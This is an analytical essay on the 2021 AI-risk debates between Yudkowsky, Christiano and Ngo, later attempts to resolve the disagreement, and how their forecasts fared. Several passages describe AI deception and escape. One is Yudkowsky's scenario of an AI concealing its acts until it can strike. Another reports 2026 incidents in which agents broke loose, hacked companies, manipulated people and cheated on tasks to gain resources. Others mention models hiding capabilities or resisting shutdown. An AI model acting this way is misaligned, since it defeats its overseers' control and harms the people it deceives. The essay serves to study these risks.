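In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano considered the Riemann hypothesis as one test of their views. Yudkowsky thought it more likely than Christiano did that a machine would prove it before rapid economic growth began. A machine proof came five years later, without that growth. Given the probabilities they stated in 2021, this outcome multiplies the odds in Yudkowsky's favour by 1.2 to 2, depending on which of his two figures applies.

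Christiano and Yudkowsky made only one bet, on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted in early 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 could win a gold medal, and a 4% chance that such an AI could solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold-medal ability by the end of 2025 above 16%.

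Christiano wrote down beforehand what he would conclude if an AI won gold and he lost. Yudkowsky would earn one bit of "epistemic credit", a doubling of the odds in his favour, because he had put the probability at 16% and Christiano had put it at 8%. Christiano would also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1.

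In July 2025 a model from OpenAI solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems and scored 35 points out of 42. Three former medallists graded each proof independently and had to agree on the score. Google's model got the same score on the same five problems (Willison, 2025). Christiano and Yudkowsky had used slightly different deadlines, which Christiano tried to clear up in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The models met both deadlines, so Yudkowsky won.

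Luck played some part in the result. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. The score was just enough for gold, so if one more problem had been hard, both companies could have missed the medal and Yudkowsky could have lost the bet. Christiano had given a 4% chance to an AI solving a problem like the sixth, and neither model solved it.

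The Riemann hypothesis followed sixteen months later, and that is hard to attribute to an easy exam. Christiano underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, as did others. The OpenAI researcher who announced the gold medal recalled that in 2021 he had forecast a score of 30% on MATH, a much easier benchmark, by July 2025, and had thought everyone else too optimistic. Yudkowsky did better than Christiano, but only modestly, since he too thought AI might well not win a gold medal by 2025.

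### What an AI does before it can escape

The pessimists never claimed that AI would stay weak until the disaster. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, on 14 September, Yudkowsky said that deep learning had overtaken part of his old argument but had not refuted the important part: "if you lose control of a sufficiently smart AGI, it will FOOM". By "FOOM" he meant that it would improve itself very rapidly and leave humans no chance to recover. Nobody has lost control of an AI that smart, so a proof, a medal or a useful coding agent is weak evidence about what would happen if somebody did.

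He did predict how AIs would behave beforehand. In his commentary on Christiano's essay, he imagined an AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its acts from its operators. He said it "will not actually originate any actions, because it doesn't want to get caught", and that a later AI, certain it could hide everything, would strike. If he is right, researchers would get little useful practice at handling small rebellions.

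According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and soon reached the internet. In July they hacked other companies, and in a similar incident an Anthropic model manipulated people. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and get resources and internet access. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem at the end of July, and an outside investigation in August found that it was much worse than the first announcements implied.

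People found out what these agents had done, and humanity survived. This supports the moderates on the order of events, since Christiano expected weaker versions of a dangerous ability to come first. It fits Yudkowsky's account of the 95% concealer less well, though he could reply that the agents didn't understand their situation well enough to see why they should wait. But the incidents also support the pessimists on the danger, because they count against the hope that useful AIs would not try to get around their operators.

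Good behaviour is harder to count as evidence for either view. Yudkowsky expected that, before an AI grasped the big picture, a less capable one would learn to avoid some of the things its operators would object to, and that the operators would most likely respond, "Yay what a good AI". He would therefore expect people to see pleasant AIs on the way to disaster, while moderates think such AIs may be a sign that training works.

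### How each side reads the record

In November 2026 Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) quotes him in *Driverless* as saying that if AI development continues as fast as possible, an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". Christiano found the previous three to six months extremely alarming and thought people had seen roughly what they might expect shortly before something really bad.

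Christiano gave shorter-term figures that month in *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down, and said the risk of a takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes AIs will find the solution as they improve.

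That is close to the hope Ngo expressed at the start of the 2021 debates, that AIs would do most of the work on alignment. Christiano now sounds far more worried than the word "moderate" suggests, but unlike the pessimists, he still gives a substantial probability to things going well even if AI development continues at full speed. The two sides have moved closer on how soon the danger will come, but much less on whether people could survive it.

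Christiano's new figures are also hard to reconcile with his best-known forecast, that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year, far above the current rate. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and transformed the economy within months, the forecast would be wrong. Christiano accepted this kind of test in 2021, when he told Yudkowsky that his prediction would be wrong if all hell broke loose in 2025, meaning a "dyson sphere" (a structure built around a star to capture its energy) and not just things feeling crazy. By his current estimate, something similar could happen in 2027.

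Yudkowsky was wrong about how people would react in public. He had pictured them in the last years "privately wondering if Eliezer was right" while convention kept them from saying so. Instead, Christiano raised the alarm on three consecutive nights in a convention centre, and a member of Congress held up Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the chamber. Christiano had written in his essay that he expected people to be alarmed before the most powerful AI arrived, and Yudkowsky had mocked the idea by pointing to the slow response to Covid-19. Yudkowsky's scepticism about what governments would do has held up better. In November, Christiano was still only hoping that they would slow AI development.

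Some critics think the same years show that evidence doesn't change the pessimists' case. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complained in November 2025 that a book with such a title should be full of evidence for its claim, and argued that its case was unfalsifiable. A milder review in Lawfare said the argument depends on three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. The events of 2026 are mostly relevant to the third question.

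In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses forecasters who moved their dates earlier after a report by the research group METR on how fast AI research was speeding up. He wrote that they should have made many of these changes months before, based on what the labs had already said. But a forecaster can move their predicted date for superintelligence from 2035 to 2028 without changing their opinion about whether it will kill everyone.

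A debate that Patel published eleven days after his interview with Christiano shows the same pattern. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge. Another crux was how well such AIs would treat people, and how much it matters that current ones mostly seem "pretty nice", so five years of progress had not settled the old disagreement about good behaviour.

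### What could still tell them apart

The economy would provide the clearest evidence for Christiano. In 2021 he predicted that yearly spending on AI research and hardware would reach something like trillions of dollars before the end, and that revenue would probably be in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, about as firm a commitment as he made in the series. He also said that 10% growth in world output clearly caused by AI would sound much more like Christiano's story than his own. The evidence would favour Yudkowsky if AI took over most AI research while the rest of the economy grew at its usual pace.

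Where the decisive system comes from would also matter. Yudkowsky thought somebody might spend $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, as happens when an industry overlooks something. Christiano expected it to come first from the part of the field where most people were already working. A superintelligence developed from mainstream language models would support Christiano's view only on takeoff. The day after their first argument, Yudkowsky wrote that he could imagine AGI arriving through mainstream methods and that he thought everybody would still die.

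On survival itself, the best candidate for separating the two views is a crux Soares named on 14 September 2021. He asked whether there would be a "longish regime of pre-scary cognition", a period in which researchers could learn to align weaker AIs well enough that the same skills would work on frightening ones. Researchers can test parts of this without risking catastrophe by developing a method on one generation of models, recording how well they expect it to work on the next, and then checking the result, especially on models that can detect when they are being watched. Evidence that the methods keep working as abilities grow would support the moderates, while the pessimists' view would gain support if the methods failed once models became good at deception, or if investigators found that models had been hiding what they could do.

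Each successful test on a more capable model should lower a pessimist's confidence, unless the pessimist predicted it beforehand as confidently as the moderates did. A pessimist can still say that the decisive failure will come with the next generation of models, and no number of successful tests can rule that out.

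## Whether more time or another format did better

Each of the three explanations implies a result for further attempts under better conditions. If the set-up was at fault, careful paraphrasing or a prepared agenda should bring views closer. If the pessimists' knowledge comes only with practice, months of working with one of them should achieve more than a written debate. If the two sides expected much the same near future, even a systematic search for tests should find few good ones. Several groups have since run exchanges that bear on these expectations, but none was a controlled experiment, because each changed several conditions at once and most involved new people.

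### One difficulty, written up by one person

In late 2022, Soares read drafts of Karnofsky's essays on AI risk and told him they left out a key difficulty of alignment. Soares later published some of these comments as *Truth and Advantage* (2023). The comments led to a long exchange over Slack, and Karnofsky wrote up both sides in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023). The two revised the text until both were reasonably happy with it, which probably took longer than the conversation. Karnofsky noted whose view each passage expressed and included Soares's verdicts, such as "I broadly endorse this". A LessWrong commenter called the result possibly the best public example of finding cruxes.

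Soares thinks an AI can't do research good enough to matter without habits such as gaining resources, keeping its options open and removing obstacles. These habits help with nearly any goal, so he argues that a powerful AI that has them is dangerous unless it also reliably refrains from obviously terrible acts. Karnofsky agreed that such an AI would be dangerous without that restraint, and that if people reward an AI for ever more impressive results, it will probably learn to refrain only where its overseers could catch it.

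To find out where they disagreed, Karnofsky chose a training method he considered unusually safe. A model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 learns to predict text until it can do a top alignment researcher's work. About ten rounds of reinforcement learning then aim to make it act exactly as one particular researcher, Alice, would. Karnofsky said that if this method had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, he would think humanity might just get lucky, but at 10% or less he would think it needed a major advance.

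Soares expected the method to fail. He thought the model would first learn easy facts about Alice, such as her favourite colour, or that she examines a network's neurons one after another. Once she has examined them all, she must work out what to do next, and the easy patterns no longer predict what she does. The model then either acquires her habits of rethinking her aims and clearing obstacles, or produces text that only looks like research. It has less chance to learn her decency, because ordinary life rarely tests it. For example, Alice doesn't murder people for their money, but someone who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips wouldn't either, because murder would be a bad way to pursue that goal.

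Karnofsky doubted that alignment research needs so much reflection. He could imagine an AI that was "dumb in many ways" doing the research very well. He also thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to stop an AI from doing egregiously awful things. The point about reflection mattered more to him, because if he came to agree with Soares about it, he would find the rest of the argument much more plausible.

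The discussion improved understanding more than it produced agreement between Soares and Karnofsky. Soares was about 85% confident that the difficulty was real. Karnofsky thought that someone who had considered it in far more detail than he had might reach 70%, but he did not adopt that figure himself. He had not understood this line of thought before, and found it a lot more reasonable than the arguments related to money pumps that he had previously had in mind instead. But he wasn't sure his overall probability of doom had changed, because he had expected to meet an argument of about this quality eventually. Soares added that his own confidence in doom came from the many separate routes to it. Losing this argument might therefore have changed his overall estimate very little too.

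Karnofsky also asked where the 85% came from. Soares described a game in which one player proposes a way for the AI to go wrong after training, and the other points to something in the training data that would have corrected it. The first player then proposes a subtler failure, and they continue until one of them has to assume something far-fetched. Soares had in effect played the game against himself, and he suspected this was a frustrating answer. His answer resembles Yudkowsky's homework exercises, so even a patient write-up had run into the same obstacle. But two people could play the game in public and let others judge the moves, although Soares warned that it would be hard to agree on who had assumed something far-fetched.

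Karnofsky replied that he did not trust Soares to have thought about the matter as well as Soares believed. He had discussed related questions with several machine learning researchers, including Christiano, and they seemed to him to understand the intuition and reject it. He called this a huge judgement call that could easily be wrong.

Karnofsky and Soares did better than the 2021 debaters at naming future evidence that could change their views. Karnofsky listed some well-regarded alignment papers and essays. He thought Soares should change his mind if an AI that was trained similarly to 2023 models, and still seemed silly in many ways, became the main contributor to work about as good as the weaker items on the list. Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if AIs were often the lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable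 on alignment.

Soares was less hopeful of a clear signal because he thinks a lot of the alignment work that other people admire is hopeless. Karnofsky recognized the risk that he would find a paper impressive, Soares would not, and both would feel vindicated. The mathematics that AI produced in 2026 is at least as interesting as the papers Karnofsky had in mind. As a result, much now depends on how good AI's alignment research is, and Karnofsky and Soares never agreed on who would judge that.

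A later reviewer of the post thought that neither side had a conclusive case and that the dispute over reflection came down to conflicting intuitions. The reviewer also questioned why ten rounds of reinforcement learning would be enough, given how much newer reasoning models had gained from it. Using a specific scenario had let Soares and Karnofsky find where they disagreed, but it tied the discussion to a way of training AI that soon looked dated.

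### A list of questions

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, prepared a list of questions for his conversation with Yudkowsky. They typed for a little over three hours, with an hour's break. Alexander asked Yudkowsky to signal when an answer was complete, and Yudkowsky began to mark where he was pausing for questions.

In Alexander and Yudkowsky, Alexander first asked why an AI would learn only to avoid getting caught stealing, when most children come to feel a real aversion to theft. Yudkowsky answered that children inherit machinery that responds to such lessons, just as an animal grows thicker fur in cold weather only because it has a built-in response to cold. After about an hour of back and forth, Alexander asked whether an AI with the brain's size and structure, and the same training data, would turn out the same way.

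Yudkowsky thought the answer to Alexander's question was so obviously no that he checked whether Alexander agreed. Alexander had expected it to be yes, perhaps by definition. Six minutes after asking, Alexander had found his mistake. He had been treating evolution and childhood learning as one process, but they are separate and work by different methods, while AI training does the work of both in one step. Yudkowsky's check took one message and worked better than the formal paraphrase that Soares had requested on 14 September 2021.

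Alexander also got a clearer account of consequentialism than Ngo had. Yudkowsky said a blender may be very good at blending apples without having that as a goal. He would think differently about a blender that spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter, forced open the drawer where the apples were, and did something similar in several different houses. That blender would be reaching the same outcome from different starting points, which is unlikely unless something is steering it there. By this standard, he thought GPT-2, an early language model, was far less consequentialist than a human, while AlphaGo was consequentialist only about Go.

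Ngo had also come with questions, and they caused trouble because they had objections behind them that Yudkowsky could not always see. Alexander mostly wanted to learn, and he typed "Got it" when he had. He did not say how likely he thought doom was before or after the discussion, so nobody can tell how much he changed his mind.

This conversation also stalled, by the signs used here for the 2021 logs. After finding his mistake, Alexander said he would have to go back over his thoughts on the subject, and he dropped it. He later offered to send links about how childhood fears persist, then dropped that too. The list kept the two men from going in circles by letting them leave a question as soon as it became difficult. This is a sensible way to learn what someone thinks, but it postpones deciding whether to agree.

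### Permission to take part

At the end of 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company, tried to turn the 2021 experiment into a regular series. It invited people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, MIRI and other organizations, giving priority to those at the labs. The default topic was how hard alignment is. Each pair exchanged messages for about two hours in a private Slack channel. Where possible, a moderator helped them find cruxes, kept the discussion moving and summarized their disagreements.

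The organizers hoped that public statements would act as small commitments and stop people from taking different positions at different times. To make it safe to speak, they also let participants clarify what they had said, remove anything sensitive, or veto publication.

Most of the people Conjecture approached were very interested, but many checked with their employers and then said they would not get approval. One OpenAI researcher completed a session, but OpenAI strongly recommended not publishing it. A session with someone at DeepMind was still awaiting approval when Conjecture announced it was pausing the project. That left two discussions ready to publish, with Christiano and John Wentworth.

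Conjecture thought its standing in the field had been too low, and encouraged someone with higher status to try again. Low standing may be part of the reason for the refusals, because Ngo and Shah had debated Yudkowsky in public while working for OpenAI and DeepMind. The refusals are better evidence for the influence of jobs and reputations than anything in the 2021 logs. They explain why some debates never happened or were never published, but not why people who had permission to talk, and did so at length, kept their opinions.

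### A year with Soares

Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI full-time from September 2022 to March 2023, then quarter-time until September 2023, on a small team that Soares loosely mentored. The team talked with Soares for about four hours a day in one week out of six, so over the year it had far more of his time than Ngo ever had of Yudkowsky's. Kwa and several teammates described the experience in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a written dialogue on LessWrong.

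Their original subject was the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for a point where an AI's abilities carry over to new situations but its good behaviour does not. Kwa had once found Soares's essay about it vague and confusing. By the end it felt perfectly natural to him, although he still gave it less than an 80% chance of being basically true. Peter Barnett, a teammate, could now put on what he called his "Nate-hat" and see why Soares would expect a given proposal to fail. He did not think people could get this picture just by reading MIRI's published work. He was also stepping back to work out his own views.

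This supports Yudkowsky's claim that some of the pessimists' knowledge is hard to convey in writing. It more weakly supports the idea that people who acquire that knowledge will come to share the pessimists' conclusion. Kwa and Barnett had chosen to spend a year learning how Soares thinks, which should have made them easier to persuade than most. Barnett was much less pessimistic about communication than MIRI seemed to be, and thought someone who is right should be able to convince other alignment researchers by talking to them.

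Practice did not teach Kwa all of Soares's method either. As Kwa describes it, one finds two conflicting intuitions, then works through concrete cases and attempts proofs until the conflict goes away. Kwa felt he had become much better at the second step, but he never learned how Soares finds the intuitions. One exercise concerned a driver who passes a cliff and feels free to swerve off it, although in a deterministic universe the driver could not have done so. Kwa saw only a confusion about the word "could" and suspected that the puzzle excites only people in a certain frame of mind. Another team member said that a person can have enough feel for an unformalized problem to work on it and still be unable to pass that feel on.

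Long contact also created a problem that a debate between equals might have avoided. Kwa had many disagreements with Soares and thought Soares could probably convince him on about a third of them. But he was too afraid to raise them all, so some arguments that might have changed his mind never took place. Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood him, and Kwa believed the team had learned to disagree less as a result.

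Privacy did not solve the problem of secrecy either. Soares kept most of his detailed models of AI from the team because they were close to ideas that could help someone build it. He judged that good researchers could manage without them, and that this team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk of sharing them.

Not all of Kwa's teammates shared his frustration. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life and found Soares's research advice incredibly valuable, but he estimated that communication problems had slowed the project by a factor of about two. They wrote the dialogue without Soares, who added comments afterwards. The dialogue is a personal account by a few people, and nobody recorded their views at the start, but it is the only account here in which someone had months to absorb a leading pessimist's way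 of thinking.

### Paid to persuade

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran two larger exchanges and measured opinions throughout. Both were between people concerned about AI and sceptics, two groups further apart than the pessimists and moderates. Most of the 2021 moderates would probably have been in the concerned group.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts in relevant fields spent June to October 2022 forecasting dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted other people's forecasts. But "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants, according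 to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023).

In comments on the announcement, some participants blamed the format. One doubted that a comment thread had ever changed their mind, and had wanted to set up a Discord server and arrange calls. Another said they often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by then. A third wondered whether belonging to a team had made people stubborn. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

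### Eight weeks with moderators

The institute's next study addressed many of these complaints. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants in April and May 2023, and described the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, mostly recommended by people in effective altruism. Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and concerned participants spent a median of 31.

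Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. They summarized each other's views and looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. They disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which Rosenberg and colleagues defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end | Range at the end |
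|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Five sceptics raised theirs and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typo. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six who became less worried cited the public and political reaction to AI. So part of this small shift came from the news rather than the other side's arguments.

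Rosenberg and colleagues also tested whether the groups understood each other by asking everyone, at the end, for the three best arguments on each side. Each group's summary of its opponents' arguments mostly matched what the opponents said. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out one point on the concerned group's list, that survival would require many things to go right. The full study illustrates this point with a remark from only one participant, so it may not have come up often.

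These summaries make simple misunderstanding an unlikely cause of the disagreement. They are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's explanation, since Ngo could also summarize an argument that he did not find compelling. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledged that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach. The institute suggested that future studies might try fewer participants, more time and in-person meetings. Kwa's team had tried something similar, and its members had learned a great deal without simply adopting Soares's views.

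### The search for cruxes, with more people

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the 33 most promising. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if that event happened. Rosenberg and colleagues could then calculate how much learning the answer would be expected to change each person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

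Even a fairly good question can be expected to provide little information. In one example, a concerned participant puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some reassuring event by 2030 at 20%. If the event happens, the participant's probability of catastrophe falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the figure rises to 29.7%. The weighted average must still be 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). The drop would be large, but the participant doesn't expect it to happen. At least half of each group had a question about this good, which is only 5 to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will occur.

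Sceptics should expect their estimates to change even less. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then be higher than 0.1%.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Sceptics would see such a finding as a demonstration of a danger they knew only from theory, while the concerned would be reassured by several years without one. The agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in 2026 did some of these things, but the question is about an evaluator's finding, not an incident.

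The economic effects of AI in the next few years, and progress in many of its abilities, were weak cruxes. Christiano and Yudkowsky had spent much of their time looking for bets on these subjects. If these forecasters are any guide, a well-drafted bet on coding revenue would not have changed either man's mind much. This supports the moderates' view that there was little to test in the short run. But it suggests that Yudkowsky's evasiveness was less responsible for the lack of tests than they thought, since people who were eager to make forecasts had the same trouble.

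The two groups also tended to wait for different evidence. The concerned group was most interested in how alignment research would go, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AIs seeking power in harmful ways. News that changed one group's views would often not change the other's.

The study did better at finding what the groups disagreed about. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, the concerned gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%. But the concerned expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Like Ngo and Yudkowsky, the groups also differed over how far to trust a theoretical argument with many steps.

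One of the more informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this was probably because people would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information, but deference could also explain it. If people were deferring to their peers, a debate between two individuals leaves out one of the things most likely to change their minds.

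Similar results occur outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely abandoned their original theory but often came away with a more nuanced view of the problem. By that standard, Karnofsky's exchange with Soares went about as well as such efforts usually do.

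### Whether the better forecasters were more worried

By the middle of 2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions in the persuasion tournament were known. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. For the gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Christiano's 8% was therefore close to the experts' 2022 forecast, and Yudkowsky's forecast of over 16% was well above those of both groups.

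Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individuals in both groups did no better than if they had simply predicted that every trend would continue, or that nothing would change. People's short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with how worried they were about the long run.

A good record on near-term questions may be a poor guide to who is right about the end of the century, so bets may not show whose judgement to trust about catastrophe. They could still have settled the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky over track records. The evidence is limited because many of the 38 questions covered things unrelated to AI, such as the price of hydrogen, though more answers will come in 2030.

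### Exchanges since the 2025 book

Much of the argument over Yudkowsky and Soares's book returned to written reviews and replies. A reply can carefully answer a whole review, but the writers cannot stop each other after one sentence to clear up a misunderstanding, the way Yudkowsky and Alexander did.

Spoken debate makes that easier. Patel's debate of November 2026 had the further advantage that Erdil and Kokotajlo each gave a probability for the same event by the same date, which Ngo and Yudkowsky had rarely done in hours of talk. From these figures they could see how far apart they were on timing, but not on their other cruxes.

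Organizers have also begun to survey their audiences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 where researchers asked people, before and after, how large they thought the existential risk from AI was, how confident they were in their answers and how high a priority the problem should have. The researchers also compared listeners who already knew the subject with those who did not. This design can separate the effect of the talk from the opinions people brought with them, which nobody could do for readers of the 2021 logs. However, most of the listeners had not spent years defending a position in public, as Ngo, Christiano and Yudkowsky had.

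## What the participants concluded about the format

Yudkowsky opened the first session in Ngo and Yudkowsky, on 5 September 2021, by saying that people disagreed about how hard alignment is and ought to resolve this somehow, "which we can hopefully fully do today". The debates failed to do that, but they could still do some good by clarifying what each side believed or by informing people who later read the logs. Several participants have judged the format, though not all by the same aim.

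### Changing each other's minds

Ngo reported several times on how far Yudkowsky had persuaded him.

| When | What Ngo reported |
|---|---|
| 14 September 2021 | He had not changed his mind much, but expected to move somewhat after more thought |
| 25 September 2021 | He now thought the risk from AI was higher than he had believed |
| 4 October 2021 | Yudkowsky's position felt more compelling after they had discussed how someone would invent nanotechnology |
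| By March 2022 | Yudkowsky's core intuitions were not too implausible, but could not support as much as he rested on them |
| After December 2025 | Yudkowsky's core argument was compelling, but not detailed enough to bear much weight |

The change on 25 September came at the end of the document in which Ngo set out his own case. He had listed some things governments could do about AI and considered how much competent effort each would take. He thought governments and wider society would probably try about as hard as they had against Covid-19, and possibly as hard as against climate change. He decided that the measures needed too much effort to justify his initial optimism about governance. Ngo found Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he had expected, though they had taken up far more of the debate.

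Ngo gave no figures, so it is hard to say how much his views changed. He credited the change to his own reflection rather than to any particular argument of Yudkowsky's, though he would probably not have written the document without the debate.

On 4 October, Ngo asked Yudkowsky what steps of thought someone would need to invent nanotechnology. Yudkowsky gave an answer he hoped would be useless to AI developers, which included throwing away the generalizations behind one's earlier answers and working out which new questions to ask. Ngo inferred that a system like AlphaFold does only a small part of this work, because it can't generate new abstract concepts, and he found the argument fairly persuasive. It made him more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would bring a sudden jump, but it also made him expect AGI later, with more time to do interesting things with narrow AI before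 then. He wasn't sure how much of the effect came from a general intuition that "intelligence is magic".

Both times, a specific case shifted Ngo's view more than hours of abstract argument did. This partly supports Yudkowsky's complaint that they kept drifting away from concrete details, though two small shifts in one person are weak evidence.

Ngo's later verdicts, given several years apart, are very similar. On Manifold, physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, he summarized the core argument as the claim that people should be careful when building things smarter than themselves. He thought this was solid enough to justify spending his career on the problem. But he also thought that anyone with a version precise enough to prove things about would be most of the way to fixing the problem, because they would know which goals were dangerous and which ones to build in. If that is right, Yudkowsky could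 not have given Ngo a fully worked-out argument in 2021 without coming close to solving alignment.

Ngo said in that interview that he had become less interested in persuasion, though he was talking about research, not the debates. He thought many people in the field wanted to hand the problem to someone more competent, and imagined that all would be well if they could persuade the world's best machine learning researchers to work on it. He had come to care less about estimates of doom, which he saw as a way of getting other people on board. He preferred to find people who would hear about a research direction and get curious.

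Yudkowsky was not always trying to win. He withheld some of his ideas about how to build AGI, so the debates are a poor test of how persuasive his full case would have been.

In the discussion that MIRI hosted in March 2022, Shah said he knew Yudkowsky thought he was biased towards optimism, and that he disagreed. Yudkowsky had told him that people can freely combine the attractive features of a future, and that any consistent story about the underlying mechanisms will be less optimistic. Shah accepted this in the abstract but did not think it had much to do with their disagreement. Someone who freely combined the most optimistic features would put the chance of doom at about zero, and Shah's estimate was already far higher than that. He could conclude from Yudkowsky's point only that the true figure was at least about zero, which is no reason to think doom nearly inevitable.

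Vaniver, who was more sympathetic to Yudkowsky, had mixed feelings about how he diagnoses other people. Vaniver wrote that Yudkowsky often matches a statement to a familiar pattern and responds to the thinking he associates with that pattern, which is only sometimes what the other person was thinking. Another LessWrong user, Raemon, replied that someone used to insist Raemon's reasons were rationalizations for a particular bias. Raemon checked the reasons and found them good, and only later realized that the bias was there as well. So a diagnosis like Yudkowsky's may be accurate without refuting the other person's argument, in which case the debaters still have to address the argument.

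### Making the positions clearer

On 14 September, Ngo said that the format was reaching diminishing returns. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, he said he was open to putting more time into the debate but wanted to think about changing how they ran it. Yudkowsky thought the format would be all right if somebody shut down the digressions.

The participants still favoured different remedies an hour later. Ngo expected a strong disagreement to remain and was unsure what would resolve it, but his best guess was that he should write longer essays to tie the separate strands together. He also thought it would help a lot if Yudkowsky wrote a fuller reply to Christiano's essay on takeoff. Soares liked the idea of a pause for writing. Yudkowsky wanted at least one session that stuck to concrete details, because "often you learn more about the abstract by talking about the concrete".

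They tried some of each, with Ngo's document in late September and another conversation on 4 October. During a break in that conversation, Soares said he thought Ngo had learned a couple of things about Yudkowsky's model, and he replied "dang" when Ngo wasn't sure he had learned much. Ngo had gathered that Yudkowsky thinks a few scientific investigations produce most of the value. He found this plausible but didn't know how useful it was for thinking about AIs that do science.

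Soares had more success with his own summary that evening, which reduced the remaining disagreement to two cruxes. One was whether AIs will acquire a "deep generality" that takes them quickly from harmless to frightening. The other was how easily people could end the period of danger with politics or with AIs that are not yet frightening. He had also suggested that they pin down specific disagreements before worrying about whether anyone could bet on them. This was sensible, because Christiano and Yudkowsky had spent a lot of time in September negotiating bets before they knew where they disagreed.

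By March 2022, Ngo thought that he and Yudkowsky had different attitudes to high-level abstractions, and that this had limited what they could achieve by discussing AI itself. He considered these differences hard to pin down, let alone resolve, and thought more debate would probably run into them again. He recommended that people try to inhabit Yudkowsky's worldview deeply enough to rederive its conclusions. They could then look for new ways to explain those conclusions, which might lead to clearer cruxes.

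This is a criticism of debate as a way to find out where people disagree, as well as to get them to agree. Ngo also concedes a good deal to Yudkowsky, who had said all along that his listeners needed practice more than another explanation. But Ngo's recommendation takes a lot of work to follow. Kwa's team at MIRI spent a year on something similar and understood Soares much better by the end, though they didn't simply come to agree with him. The recommendation is also risky, because long familiarity can make an idea feel natural even if it is false.

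Ngo seems to have followed part of his own advice. In the Manifold interview, he said that he now works on agent foundations, which tries to understand intelligence theoretically by building on fields such as game theory and probability theory. MIRI first became known for this kind of research. Ngo has taken up the same sort of question as Yudkowsky, but his main idea is that all intelligence is in an important way the work of many agents, whereas he describes Yudkowsky's framework as focused on a single, extremely intelligent system.

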